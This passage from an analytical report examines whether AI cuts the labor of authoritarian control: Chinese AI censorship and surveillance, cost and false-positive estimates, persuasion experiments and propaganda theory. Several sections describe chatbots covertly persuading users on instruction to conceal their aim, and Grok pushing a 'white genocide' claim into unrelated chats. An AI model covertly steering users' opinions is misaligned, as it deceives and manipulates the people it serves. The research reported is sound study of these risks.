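| Judging | Removes clear violations | Decide about satire, coded remarks and new subjects |
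| Linking to a person | Matches faces, phones and accounts | Question people and check the match |
| Deciding | Rates people and recommends a response | Approve the recommendation or overrule it |
| Acting | Deletes posts and blocks accounts | Visit, question and arrest people |

Machines already collected most of the information before language models existed. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites an estimate of 600 million cameras in China's national Skynet program. By 2021, the City Brain system in Shanghai's Pudong district drew on at least 290,000 cameras. A town in the district later ordered software to spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered.

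Image recognition also helps link a record to a person. In 2020, the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that a system in Hangzhou had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Such stories come from the police and the companies that sell them equipment. Ryan and colleagues warn that both have reasons to exaggerate.

Software can influence a decision even when a person makes it. Prosecutors in Shanghai use a system that recommends whether to prosecute. If they want to drop a case against its advice, they have to explain why and fill in an approval form, so agreeing with it is less work.

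### The 38 categories

Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server with links to Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company. China Media Project analyzed a small part of the data, which gives some idea of how AI does the reading. That part consisted of articles from 2024, each with the same instruction for a language model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator" and decide which of 38 categories the article belonged to.

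Some categories, such as culture and sports, were harmless. Military affairs, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. Social developments included emergencies and complaints about living conditions, which are likely to anger the public. One of the articles advised families whose relatives the Shanghai police had held without charge. The instruction's only specific example in any category was Taiwan's politics, under current affairs.

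Analysts had monitored public opinion in this way since about 2008. The industry grew out of a 2007 scandal, when parents searching for missing children exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 workers in slave-like conditions. Outrage spread online faster than officials could contain it. By 2013, local governments made up 57 percent of the industry's clients.

The instruction was to identify what an article was about, but not whether it was hostile or true. The military articles included one that called the Korean peninsula a "powder keg" and another that suited the government, about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers. The dataset is therefore good evidence that someone used AI to sort articles, but weak evidence that AI decided what to suppress. China Media Project could not confirm whether Baidu had made the dataset or whether a regulator had chosen the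 categories. The labels may also have been meant to train another AI system.

### Why companies still hire reviewers

Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of China's online censorship and deletes banned material within seconds. Some of this censorship doesn't need a language model. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about "immortality" that never arrived, and a list of banned words could have blocked it.

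In his Carnegie Endowment essay, Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democratic activist and former legislator, finds that companies still use people for the difficult cases. Ryan and colleagues find the same. On Baidu's review platform, AI first sorts items into high-risk and standard queues. People then judge satire, coded language and remarks that depend on context, and the company uses their decisions to train the AI further.

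Ryan and colleagues also examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 for reviewers. Employers asked for "political acumen" and a sense of which news might become sensitive. Most of the jobs required little more than a bachelor's degree, and the most common pay was ¥3,000 to ¥6,000 a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers also had to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could correct them, which helps make human reviewers unnecessary.

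The advertisements show that companies were still hiring reviewers, but not how many they had or how much each one handled. Language models have also improved a lot since 2025, and Ryan and colleagues expect the need for reviewers to shrink.

Law gives one reason why some of the need for human labor may remain, which scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment keep quiet or speak in code, so the software has few examples of the speech it should catch. A government could add posts from X or Facebook to the training data, but people there discuss Chinese politics in different words. Studies that simulated this approach found that the extra data did not make up for the missing examples.

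The problem is probably smaller for language models than for earlier software, which had to learn each category from many labeled examples. The instruction in the leaked dataset just described the categories in words. A model trained on a wide range of text can recognize a complaint about corruption without having been shown one that a censor deleted. But it can't predict which subject the party will forbid next week, or always tell what a new joke refers to.

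Models are also weak in minority languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to profit from building good models for their languages. Some companies therefore advertise for reviewers who can read Uyghur or Tibetan. The government is paying for a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models to monitor opinion in these and other minority languages.

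### What it costs to read everyone's messages

Model prices give a rough idea of what machine reading costs. Suppose a person sends 100 messages a day, averaging 15 words. Each evening a model reads that day's messages along with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and writes a verdict of 50 tokens:

messages: 1,500 words ≈ 2,000 tokens a day

reading: 3,000 tokens × 365 days ≈ 1.1 million tokens a year

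writing: 50 tokens × 365 days ≈ 18,000 tokens a year

The earlier estimate for AI persuasion assumed a strong model that costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. A small model might cost $0.25 and $2, within the range developers charged in early 2026.

A human reading 250 words a minute would need 36.5 hours to read the same messages. Working 1,500 hours a year, one reader could cover 41 people. The table uses an assumed wage of $630 a month, the middle of the range in the job advertisements.

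| Who reads the messages | Cost per person per year | Cost for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| About 24,300 human readers | $184 | $184 million |
| Strong model | $5.93 | $5.9 million |
| Small model | $0.31 | $310,000 |

The strong model is about 31 times cheaper than human readers, and the small one is about 590 times cheaper. Reading the messages of all 1.4 billion people in China would take 34 million human readers, 17 times the number of uniformed police in the country. The small model could do it for about $430 million a year. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent $198.5 billion on public security in 2019, so the model would cost about 0.2 percent of that budget.

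The estimate leaves out phone calls, pictures and video, and the cost of engineers, storage and collecting the messages. Even if these made it ten times as expensive, China could afford it. But the government would save far less than the difference in the table, because no agency would have paid people to read everything. Cheap machine reading mainly lets the government read messages that nobody read before.

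### A hundred innocent people for each target

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is someone the police really want to find. Over a year, the system flags all of these people, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. For a million people, that gives:

real targets: 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

innocent people flagged: 999,900 × 1% ≈ 10,000

innocent people for each target: 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100

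The system wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent people, but innocent people outnumber the guilty by so much that they make up 99 percent of everyone it flags.

How much work this creates depends on how long each flag takes to handle. If a clerk could clear each one in two hours, the roughly 10,100 flags would keep 13 or 14 people busy for a year. If each took an investigator 40 hours, the same flags would require about 270 investigators. At that rate, the whole of China would need about 377,000, nearly four times Pei's estimate of the domestic security agency's staff. Even if AI removed the shortage of readers, the state could therefore still be short of investigators.

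Wrongly flagging only 1 percent of innocent people over a whole year is also a demanding standard, because the model in the example assesses each person 365 times. If it wrongly flagged a random 1 percent of the daily batches, about 97 percent of innocent people would get at least one flag during the year. To keep the annual figure at 1 percent, it could wrongly flag only about one batch in 36,000.

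Software can also do some of the checking. Suppose a stronger model reviewed the flags, cleared 90 percent of the innocent people and kept 90 percent of the real targets. That would leave 1,000 innocent people and 90 targets, or about 11 innocent people for each target. But the second model would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes, since both might wrongly flag the same sarcastic joke.

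Mistakes matter less to censors than to police because they create less work. Deleting a harmless post takes no staff time at the company, and Ryan and colleagues write that users have no formal way to appeal. Police can also save time by not checking flags, as in Xinjiang, where officers had orders to follow a system that wrongly rated some people as high risk. But then they have more people to question or detain.

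### Did AI make censorship a hundred times cheaper?

In a reply to Beth Barnes's 2021 essay, one writer imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper in 2026. The writer offered this as a plausible scenario rather than a firm prediction, and thought it would require only more aggressive use of existing language model techniques.

For reading alone, the scenario was about right, since the estimated savings of 31 and 590 times fall on either side of 100. But the savings that companies and officials report for larger parts of a job are much smaller:

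- Eefung, a company in Changsha that sells monitoring software, advertises a product that makes analysts more than ten times as efficient at writing reports on public opinion, according to Ryan and colleagues.
- Chinese state television reported in early 2025 that machines did about 60 percent of data labeling, according to China Media Project. That would let the same staff label 2.5 times as much.
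- In Anhui province, an AI system reportedly cut the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50 to 70 percent, so they could handle two to three times as many.

None of these figures measures censorship as a whole, and the people who supplied them had reasons to make them look good.

It is hard for AI to cut the work a hundredfold if people still have to check some of the material. If reviewers look at 5 percent of posts and spend as long on each as before, AI can reduce their work by at most a factor of 20. A hundredfold reduction would require them to look at no more than 1 percent. The job advertisements don't show what share of posts reviewers check.

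Total spending may not have fallen. Ryan and colleagues write that demand for censorship work has surged, and cite a count of more than 3,000 staffing firms that recruited or supplied reviewers in 2025. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the cost of public security. Each post may have become much cheaper to censor while companies checked many more of them. The scenario was right about what the technology could do by 2026, but there is no good evidence that a Chinese censor now does the work of a hundred.

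### Files on chosen people

Police also use AI to research people they have already identified. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that used the company's chatbot, Claude, between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators compiled files on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan organizations and followers of the banned religious movement Falun Gong. They collected dates of birth, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings. An officer could have done this research by hand, but for far fewer people.

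Others have tried to find targets automatically. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. Another user wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social networks for political and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either tool, so these cases are stronger evidence that people wanted to build such tools than that police had them.

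A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the police called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one status report claimed that 300 operators worked on these operations in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mainly with models that ran on their own computers.

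The operation still needed hundreds of people. They ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and filed false complaints to get critics suspended from social networks. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives. OpenAI could match some of these claims to posts online but could not confirm the number of staff. The reports also don't show how many people the same work would have taken without AI. Much of the work reached almost nobody. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments.

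### Does AI only supplement the organization?

Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on people and organization, with technology as a supplement. The 300 operators fit this view. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the research organization RAND, Mei (2026) calls the use of AI in internal security "a workaround, not a restructuring". Xi has centralized authority over security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries out the work. AI is meant to give the central government a better view of what is going on.

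Police records have long been fragmented. NetAskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters* describes a major effort in 2017 to get provincial police forces to digitize and combine them. A language model can read a file in seconds, but only if the department holding it agrees to share it.

AI systems also rely on people for some of their information. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes predictive policing that draws on street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media, and reports from social services, which people have to write after visiting families.

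Other writers think AI makes a much larger difference. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically supply the labor to enforce China's new ethnic unity law at the scale it needs. KION, a California news station, quotes Nathan Attrill, who worked on the Australian study, as saying that AI lets the party monitor "more people, more closely, with less effort".

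The ethnic unity legislation would be hard to enforce with AI because it bars parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, even at home. A model can search a mother's messages for such ideas, but it can't detect what she tells her child at dinner unless a device picks up the conversation or someone reports her.

Judging by Pei's figures, AI could replace most of the informants' reports. About 97 percent of them concern public opinion and everyday problems, and the police can now use software to learn much of this from what people post, at least where they still dare to post it. The other 3 percent concern the government's opponents, who have the most reason to avoid monitored platforms, so the police could still depend on informants for many of the reports about organized opponents.

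### What software misses

If two friends leave their phones at home and go for a walk, their conversation leaves nothing for software to read, but the police can get all of it if one of them is an informant. An informant can also ask questions, attend a meeting and notice who seems nervous. An AI with a fake account could question people in an online group, but it couldn't join a conversation held in person.

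Avoiding devices also makes opposition harder, because a protest movement has to reach strangers and people can talk safely on a walk only with someone they already trust. If monitoring keeps dissidents off the internet, it weakens them even though the police learn nothing about their plans.

People who stay online can use coded talk. Chinese users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones, and Law believes this creativity can still outpace the software. But a code reaches only the people who understand it, and once millions do, the censors can learn it too. New codes are most useful in the short time before that happens. In the 2022 COVID protests, people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave software no words to detect. Police traced some of them through their phones, but only after the protests had taken place.

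Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, because their coded posts could help the government train its censorship software.

Software can also miss the importance of what it reads, as people often have. Tsarist censors allowed Karl Marx's *Capital* into Russia because they thought it was dull economics. In 1989, the Stasi similarly underestimated how quickly New Forum would grow. A language model could have summarized the informant's report on the group in seconds, but it might have made the same mistake.

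## Would people still pay attention and believe?

Software can delete a post without anyone's cooperation, but it can persuade only people who listen to it. AI makes messages easier to produce, but people have no more time to read them. The Soviet party already faced this problem when its agitators struggled to attract even half of their intended audience.

### What a listener costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of changing one voter's mind with a chatbot, including the cost of getting the voter to talk to it. The study first measured the effect on people who do talk to one, in an online survey of 5,198 people. Some chatted with an AI about whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that residents pay. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing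 that they should. Both the chat and the video raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

The researchers then looked for people willing to have such a conversation. They tried advertising on Meta, which owns Facebook, and checked how much it would cost to use Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

| How to find listeners | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
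|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements that offered $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column divides the cost of a conversation by the 5-point effect. The AI itself cost only about 5 cents per conversation, so a free model would hardly have helped:

with the AI's actual cost: $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

with a free AI: $3.63 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $73

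Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading someone with ordinary video advertisements costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. But they assumed that the chatbot would be as persuasive in real life as in the survey, while an advertisement would keep only 1 percent of its effect. The 1 percent figure was the lowest guess among 12 experts they asked. The median guess was 14 percent, which would lower the advertisements' cost to about $7 per person persuaded.

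The chatbot's costs may have fallen since then. Three of the same researchers report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that later models surpassed human persuaders. If a better model had twice the lasting effect, the cost per person persuaded would halve, but nearly all the money would still go toward finding listeners.

Few people accepted the invitation to talk. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 minds.

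Longer contact would cost much more. The invented example at the start of this report assumed 500 hours per convert. If the target had to be paid the £12 an hour, or about $15.60, that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their listeners, the total would be:

human persuader: 500 × ($20 + $15.60) = $17,800

AI persuader: 500 × ($1.13 + $15.60) ≈ $8,400

The AI's time costs about one-eighteenth as much as the human's, but using AI cuts the cost of the whole program by only about half. A movement doesn't have to pay people to listen if they enjoy the conversation, as many guests of the Unification Church did, or if it can force them to take part.

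### Xuexi Qiangguo

The Chinese Communist Party has tried to require attention through a phone app, Xuexi Qiangguo, which it launched in 2019. China Observers' *Xi Jinping's Ideology in the Age of AI* translates the name as "Study the Great Nation". *Xuexi*, the word for "study", can also be read as "study Xi". The app is officially voluntary, but many workplaces, schools and universities encourage or require people to use it. Users earn points for reading articles, watching videos and taking quizzes, so a manager can check their scores without attending a meeting with them.

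A score is poor evidence that anyone was paying attention, because some users let videos play while they did something else, and programmers wrote scripts that opened articles and scrolled through them. The China scholar Victor Mair describes similar evasion in Language Log's *The perils of AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the PRC* (2023). His Chinese students said that their parents, who were party members, risked demotion or dismissal if they didn't spend hours reading official material on their phones and answering questions about it. Many paid other people or used software to do it for them. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the app. It may describe an earlier program, because its rough date of 2017 is before Xuexi Qiangguo existed.

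AI makes this kind of cheating easier. Mair also repeats a rumor then going around Beijing that people were using ChatGPT to write their ideology homework for the party. Today's models could easily do such homework, so they save labor for people who have to pretend to study as well as for propagandists.

The party could use AI to make the test harder. In 2024 the authorities announced a language model trained on Xi Jinping's political thought, and such a model could question each user in conversation. But the user could pass the questions to another chatbot unless somebody was watching. Dr. Vincent could not have sent a substitute to group study, because his cellmates were in the room with him.

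### People who already talk to AI

Many people already talk to AI by choice, which is the strongest evidence against a shortage of attention. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. A company with that many users doesn't have to buy advertisements to find an audience.

A rough calculation shows how much this attention could be worth. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share applied to OpenAI's users, and each had just one conversation a week, that would give:

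1.2 billion × 5.75% = 69 million conversations a week

69 million × $3.63 ≈ $250 million a week to get as many through advertisements

But users decide what to talk about. Only about 0.5 percent of conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for advice on how to vote. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built for their eight-week experiment, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent. People who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

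The experiment also suggests that people pay little attention to passing remarks. Among users who had received at least one covert argument about basic income, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Users who talked more often about subjects that gave the chatbot an opening had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest openings, but their opinions didn't change any more than the latter group's did.

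The same platform was more persuasive when its users had a reason to concentrate. In an earlier test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot and instructed it to present social media favorably to some of them. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A chatbot's owner could therefore gain a good deal of influence by getting people to discuss a chosen subject, but would have to give them a reason to do so, and attachment to a companion chatbot might be one.

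The difficulty of getting attention may explain why AI persuasion is so much easier to find in experiments than outside them. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion having an effect in the real world. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) ranks current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional, even though it has beaten experts, because its effects outside the lab seem so small. That ranking is based mostly on observers not having noticed larger effects, and a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice.

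### Are people hard to persuade?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. His argument starts from evolution. If listeners were easy to fool, speakers would take advantage of them, and listeners would eventually do better to ignore everyone. But people rely heavily on what others tell them, so they must have ways to protect themselves from being fooled.

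Mercier calls these protections "open vigilance". People compare a new claim with what they already believe and consider the arguments for it. They also judge whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. He concludes that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they go against people's interests or existing beliefs, and succeed mainly by telling people what they were already inclined to accept. He also argues that people who are too exhausted or confused to think carefully fall back on their old beliefs, rather than believing anything they are told.

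Some of the AI evidence fits this account. Chatbots were more persuasive when they used facts and evidence, and less so when they tried to build rapport, as one would expect if people were weighing arguments. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants moved toward the AI's position over three rounds of conversation, but more slowly on a political topic than on a non-political one. The country they thought the model came from made no difference.

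But people were poor at protecting themselves from false claims. A chatbot could promote conspiracy theories about as effectively as it could argue against them. Someone who hears dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes can judge whether they fit together, but has no time to check them. Open vigilance seems to protect people better against bad arguments than against good arguments that rely on invented facts.

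Mercier could reply that these participants had little to lose by changing their minds, so the experiments can't refute his claim that people resist when their own interests are at stake. The experiments are stronger evidence against his claim about existing beliefs, because many participants who initially opposed a policy came to support it.

A chatbot might also earn trust by being useful in other ways. During the first four weeks of the experiment by Velez and colleagues, before any covert persuasion, participants used the platform for tasks such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The covert arguments later had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted the platform, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Mercier's account suggests why usefulness might not be enough, since an assistant can plan trips well and still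 work for someone who wants to mislead you.

### Do labels make people more careful?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling people that a message came from AI makes it less persuasive, as it should if they distrust machines. The study had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

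The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points, and the labels made no significant difference. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so doubt about the label can't explain the result. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. The researchers had chosen policies on which few people had firm views.

Labels don't seem to make much difference in conversation either. Chen and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot was a human and others that it was an AI, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. In the studies in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI label made a chatbot more persuasive. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw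 no point in trying to persuade it. This effect may depend on the topic, since Chen and colleagues didn't find it in conversations about immigration.

Some earlier research pointed the other way. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But as Chen and colleagues point out, people's ratings of how persuasive a message is rarely match its effect on opinions.

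Information about the persuader's purpose is more useful. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

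| What participants saw | Average change in opinion, points |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| Notice that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 |
| The same notice plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing from the plain notice, because 98 or 99 percent of each group recognized that they were talking to an AI. Learning the chatbot's purpose made people argue back more and halved the effect, which supports Mercier's view that people consider a speaker's motives. But people who knew what the chatbot was trying to do still moved 6 points toward its position. They had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas people outside an experiment could leave.

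Other warnings have had less effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot got about 61 percent of people to choose a product it was promoting. With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, the figure was 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that when people were warned about a chatbot's tendency to flatter, they trusted it slightly less and wanted to use it less, but were about as likely to be influenced by its advice as without the warning.

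An indoctrinator who controls the chatbot is unlikely to reveal its purpose, and a law requiring disclosure works only to the extent that it is enforced. But a rival or a journalist could reveal the chatbot's purpose.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Some propaganda may work without persuading anyone. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that a government can use propaganda to show its strength. A weak government would lack the resources to fill the newspapers, classrooms and television schedule with its slogans. People who find the slogans ridiculous can still conclude that a government with those resources could also crush a protest.

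Huang surveyed Chinese university students, who have to take courses in official ideology. Students who knew the official messages better were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better at keeping control and were less willing to take part in dissent. These are correlations, and students who were already cautious may have studied harder. In later experiments, Huang found that crude propaganda could lower people's opinion of the government and still make them less willing to protest.

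If Huang is right, AI could make propaganda less effective as a signal of power. Only a powerful party could organize two million Soviet agitators, but a small group with a language model can now produce a million messages. It is still hard to make millions of people attend a meeting or use an app every day, so Xuexi Qiangguo could still work as a signal, even on people who cheat. A doctor who pays for a script to collect points has learned nothing about Xi's ideas, but knows that the party can make doctors go to this trouble.

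In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explains why such compliance can last for years and then suddenly collapse. He uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly professing views one doesn't hold. Lying about one's opinions is unpleasant, but people who are honest can lose their jobs or their freedom. That danger shrinks as more people speak out, so everyone watches what others do.

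Kuran illustrated this with a society of ten people. One will protest whatever the others do. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the ninth, who waits for eight. The tenth will never join. At first, only one person protests, and the society looks content. Then the second person has a bad experience with an official and becomes willing to join a single protester. With two people protesting, the third joins, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting, although only the second person's willingness to protest changed.

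This resembles the sudden growth of New Forum in East Germany in 1989. Preference falsification misleads the government as well as the citizens, because nobody can tell how many people are only pretending to support it. AI that reads private messages could give a government a better estimate, provided people write what they think. Fake accounts could also help the government by making opponents believe they are alone.

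Huang and Kuran's work matters to the labor argument because it offers another explanation of how a few officials could control millions of people. The officials needed only to look strong and keep each doubter from learning how many others there were, so they didn't have to persuade everyone individually. A regime that relies on these methods gains little from better persuaders unless it wants support that would survive a crisis.

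### If every side has cheap persuaders

Most persuasion experiments give one side a chatbot and the other side nothing. In a country with several parties, they could all use the same models, and their efforts might cancel out. How far they do depends on how many people each side reaches. Suppose that one party's chatbot talks to 60 percent of voters and its rival's to 40 percent, and that each conversation moves opinion by 10 points:

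10 × (60% − 40%) = 2 points in favor of the larger party

If better AI made both chatbots twice as persuasive, the larger party's gain would double to 4 points. The effects of equally persuasive chatbots cancel out only if both sides reach the same number of people. Otherwise, improving both chatbots equally increases the gain for the side that reaches more people.

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to ask what the people in power would want the public to think if changing its opinion took few resources. In each period of the model, a governing elite wants one of two policies, depending on circumstances that change at random. The elite can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can win more support, but the resources needed rise faster than the number of people it has to win over.

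Suppose getting the policy it wants is worth 1 to the elite, and the cost of changing opinion is:

cost = 25 × (share of the public won over)²

If 35 percent of the public supports the policy, the elite has to win over another 15 percent. That costs 25 × 0.15² ≈ 0.56, which is worth paying. If only 20 percent supports it, winning over another 30 percent costs 2.25, and the elite gives up.

The elite also has to think about the next period, when it may want the opposite policy. If 80 percent of the public supports today's policy, reversing it will be too expensive. If the public is split evenly, the elite can carry out either policy at no cost. Kunievsky proves that a single elite will therefore either leave opinion alone or move it closer to an even split. The cheaper persuasion is, the faster the elite moves opinion toward that split. If the cost in the example fell to a fifth, winning over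 the missing 30 percent would cost 0.45, which the elite could afford.

In the second version of the model, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly split public is now a risk, because the next government can reverse everything without shifting anyone's opinion. The current government may prefer to build a majority just large enough that the rival would gain nothing overall by overturning it. In the example, that takes 70 percent support, because moving 20 percent of the public back would cost the rival 25 × 0.2² = 1, which equals what it would gain.

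If persuasion cost a fifth as much, a majority would have to be about 95 percent to be safe. If it cost slightly less than that, even unanimous support would not be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of many periods, both elites then push opinion toward an even split, because neither can lock in a majority and each wants to be able to get its way when its turn comes. So competition between elites can keep a society more united, but only while persuasion is fairly expensive.

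The model shows what an elite might want under its assumptions, and Kunievsky doesn't test it against data. In the model, "polarization" means only that opinion is close to evenly split, whether or not the two sides hate each other. The model also assumes that the public doesn't remember earlier manipulation or tire of it, and that only the party in power can persuade anyone. Each of these assumptions makes opinion easier to steer than it probably is.

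The model also fits indoctrination poorly. An elite that always wanted the same policy would have no reason to keep the public divided, and an indoctrinator usually wants everyone to accept a single doctrine. The model fits better when a party often changes its line and needs followers who will change with it.

### Who controls the channel?

A company that owns a popular chatbot can reach its users more easily than any outside campaign, but it has to avoid driving them away. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people quickly noticed. Subtler attempts can also put users off. The researchers had a chatbot answer 437 opening messages again, this time with instructions to persuade openly, and used software to predict which replies users would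 like. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones.

Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and looking for sudden changes in the answers. Getting caught matters only if users can switch to another chatbot. Language Log notes that the Chinese government told technology companies not to offer access to ChatGPT. Users who dislike an approved chatbot's political opinions can switch to another approved one, but the government can require all of them to give the same answers. Soviet listeners with wired speakers were in a similar position, except that a speaker could not answer their objections.

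## Does physical control still need people?

A government that approves every chatbot can limit what people hear from one, but people can still put the phone down. A prisoner can't leave, so a persuader doesn't have to interest him, and no friend or foreign broadcast will contradict the lesson afterwards. The people who want him to change also decide when he eats and sleeps, and what happens to him if he argues.

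Custody gives the captor an audience. The captor doesn't have to pay people to listen, but does have to pay for the labor of holding them. Custody doesn't make a doctrine convincing, though, and most of the Westerners who went through thought reform in Chinese prisons turned against the doctrine after their release.

### The work of holding people

| Task | Who usually does it | What machines can do |
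|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Police, often with a local official who knows the household | Find the person |
| Guarding | Guards in shifts, day and night | Watch through cameras and lock doors |
| Transport | Drivers and an escort | Track the vehicle, and drive it on some roads |
| Food and medical care | Cooks, cleaners, nurses and doctors | Keep records and order supplies |
| Punishment | Guards, and sometimes other prisoners | Block someone's phone, travel or pay |

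Guarding takes a lot of people because it never stops. If each guard works 1,500 hours a year, keeping one on duty at all times takes almost six:

8,760 hours in a year ÷ 1,500 ≈ 5.8 guards

Suppose one guard on duty can look after 50 detainees. A million detainees would then need:

1,000,000 ÷ 50 × 5.84 ≈ 117,000 guards

At $630 a month, the wage assumed earlier for Chinese content reviewers, guards would cost about $880 a year per detainee, or 24 cents per hour of study if detainees studied ten hours a day. Researchers paid their volunteers about $15.60 an hour to listen. Food, buildings and police would add to the cost of custody, but even ten times the cost of the guards would be only $2.40 an hour. So a state that already has guards and cells could get more use out of AI tutors than a movement that has to attract its audience.

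### Police, guests and camps in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, a region of about 24 million people in northwestern China, is the best recent test of whether technology reduces this labor. The government used both advanced surveillance and a very large staff there. Human Rights Watch (2019) writes that the authorities have intensified repression of 13 million Turkic Muslims, most of them Uyghurs, in the name of fighting terrorism.

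In *Chen Quanguo* (2017), the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold studied police recruitment in Xinjiang. The paper is named after the party secretary who took over the region in August 2016. In Chen's first year, Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs, many times the usual number. Most were for assistant police on contracts, and many of these recruits staffed small new police stations on the streets.

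24 million residents ÷ 100,000 jobs = 240 residents per new job

East Germany had one Stasi employee for every 176 people, but Xinjiang's new jobs were in addition to its existing police. Some of the new jobs may have stayed vacant.

The government also sent officials to live with Muslim families. *Eradicating Ideological Viruses* (2018), an earlier Human Rights Watch report, describes a program that mobilized more than a million officials. From early 2018, they were supposed to spend at least five days in people's homes every two months. They asked their hosts about their lives and political views, taught them Mandarin and party doctrine, and reported what they learned. Families could not refuse the visits. If each official spent eight hours a day with the hosts, the total would be:

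1 million officials × 30 days × 8 hours = 240 million hours a year

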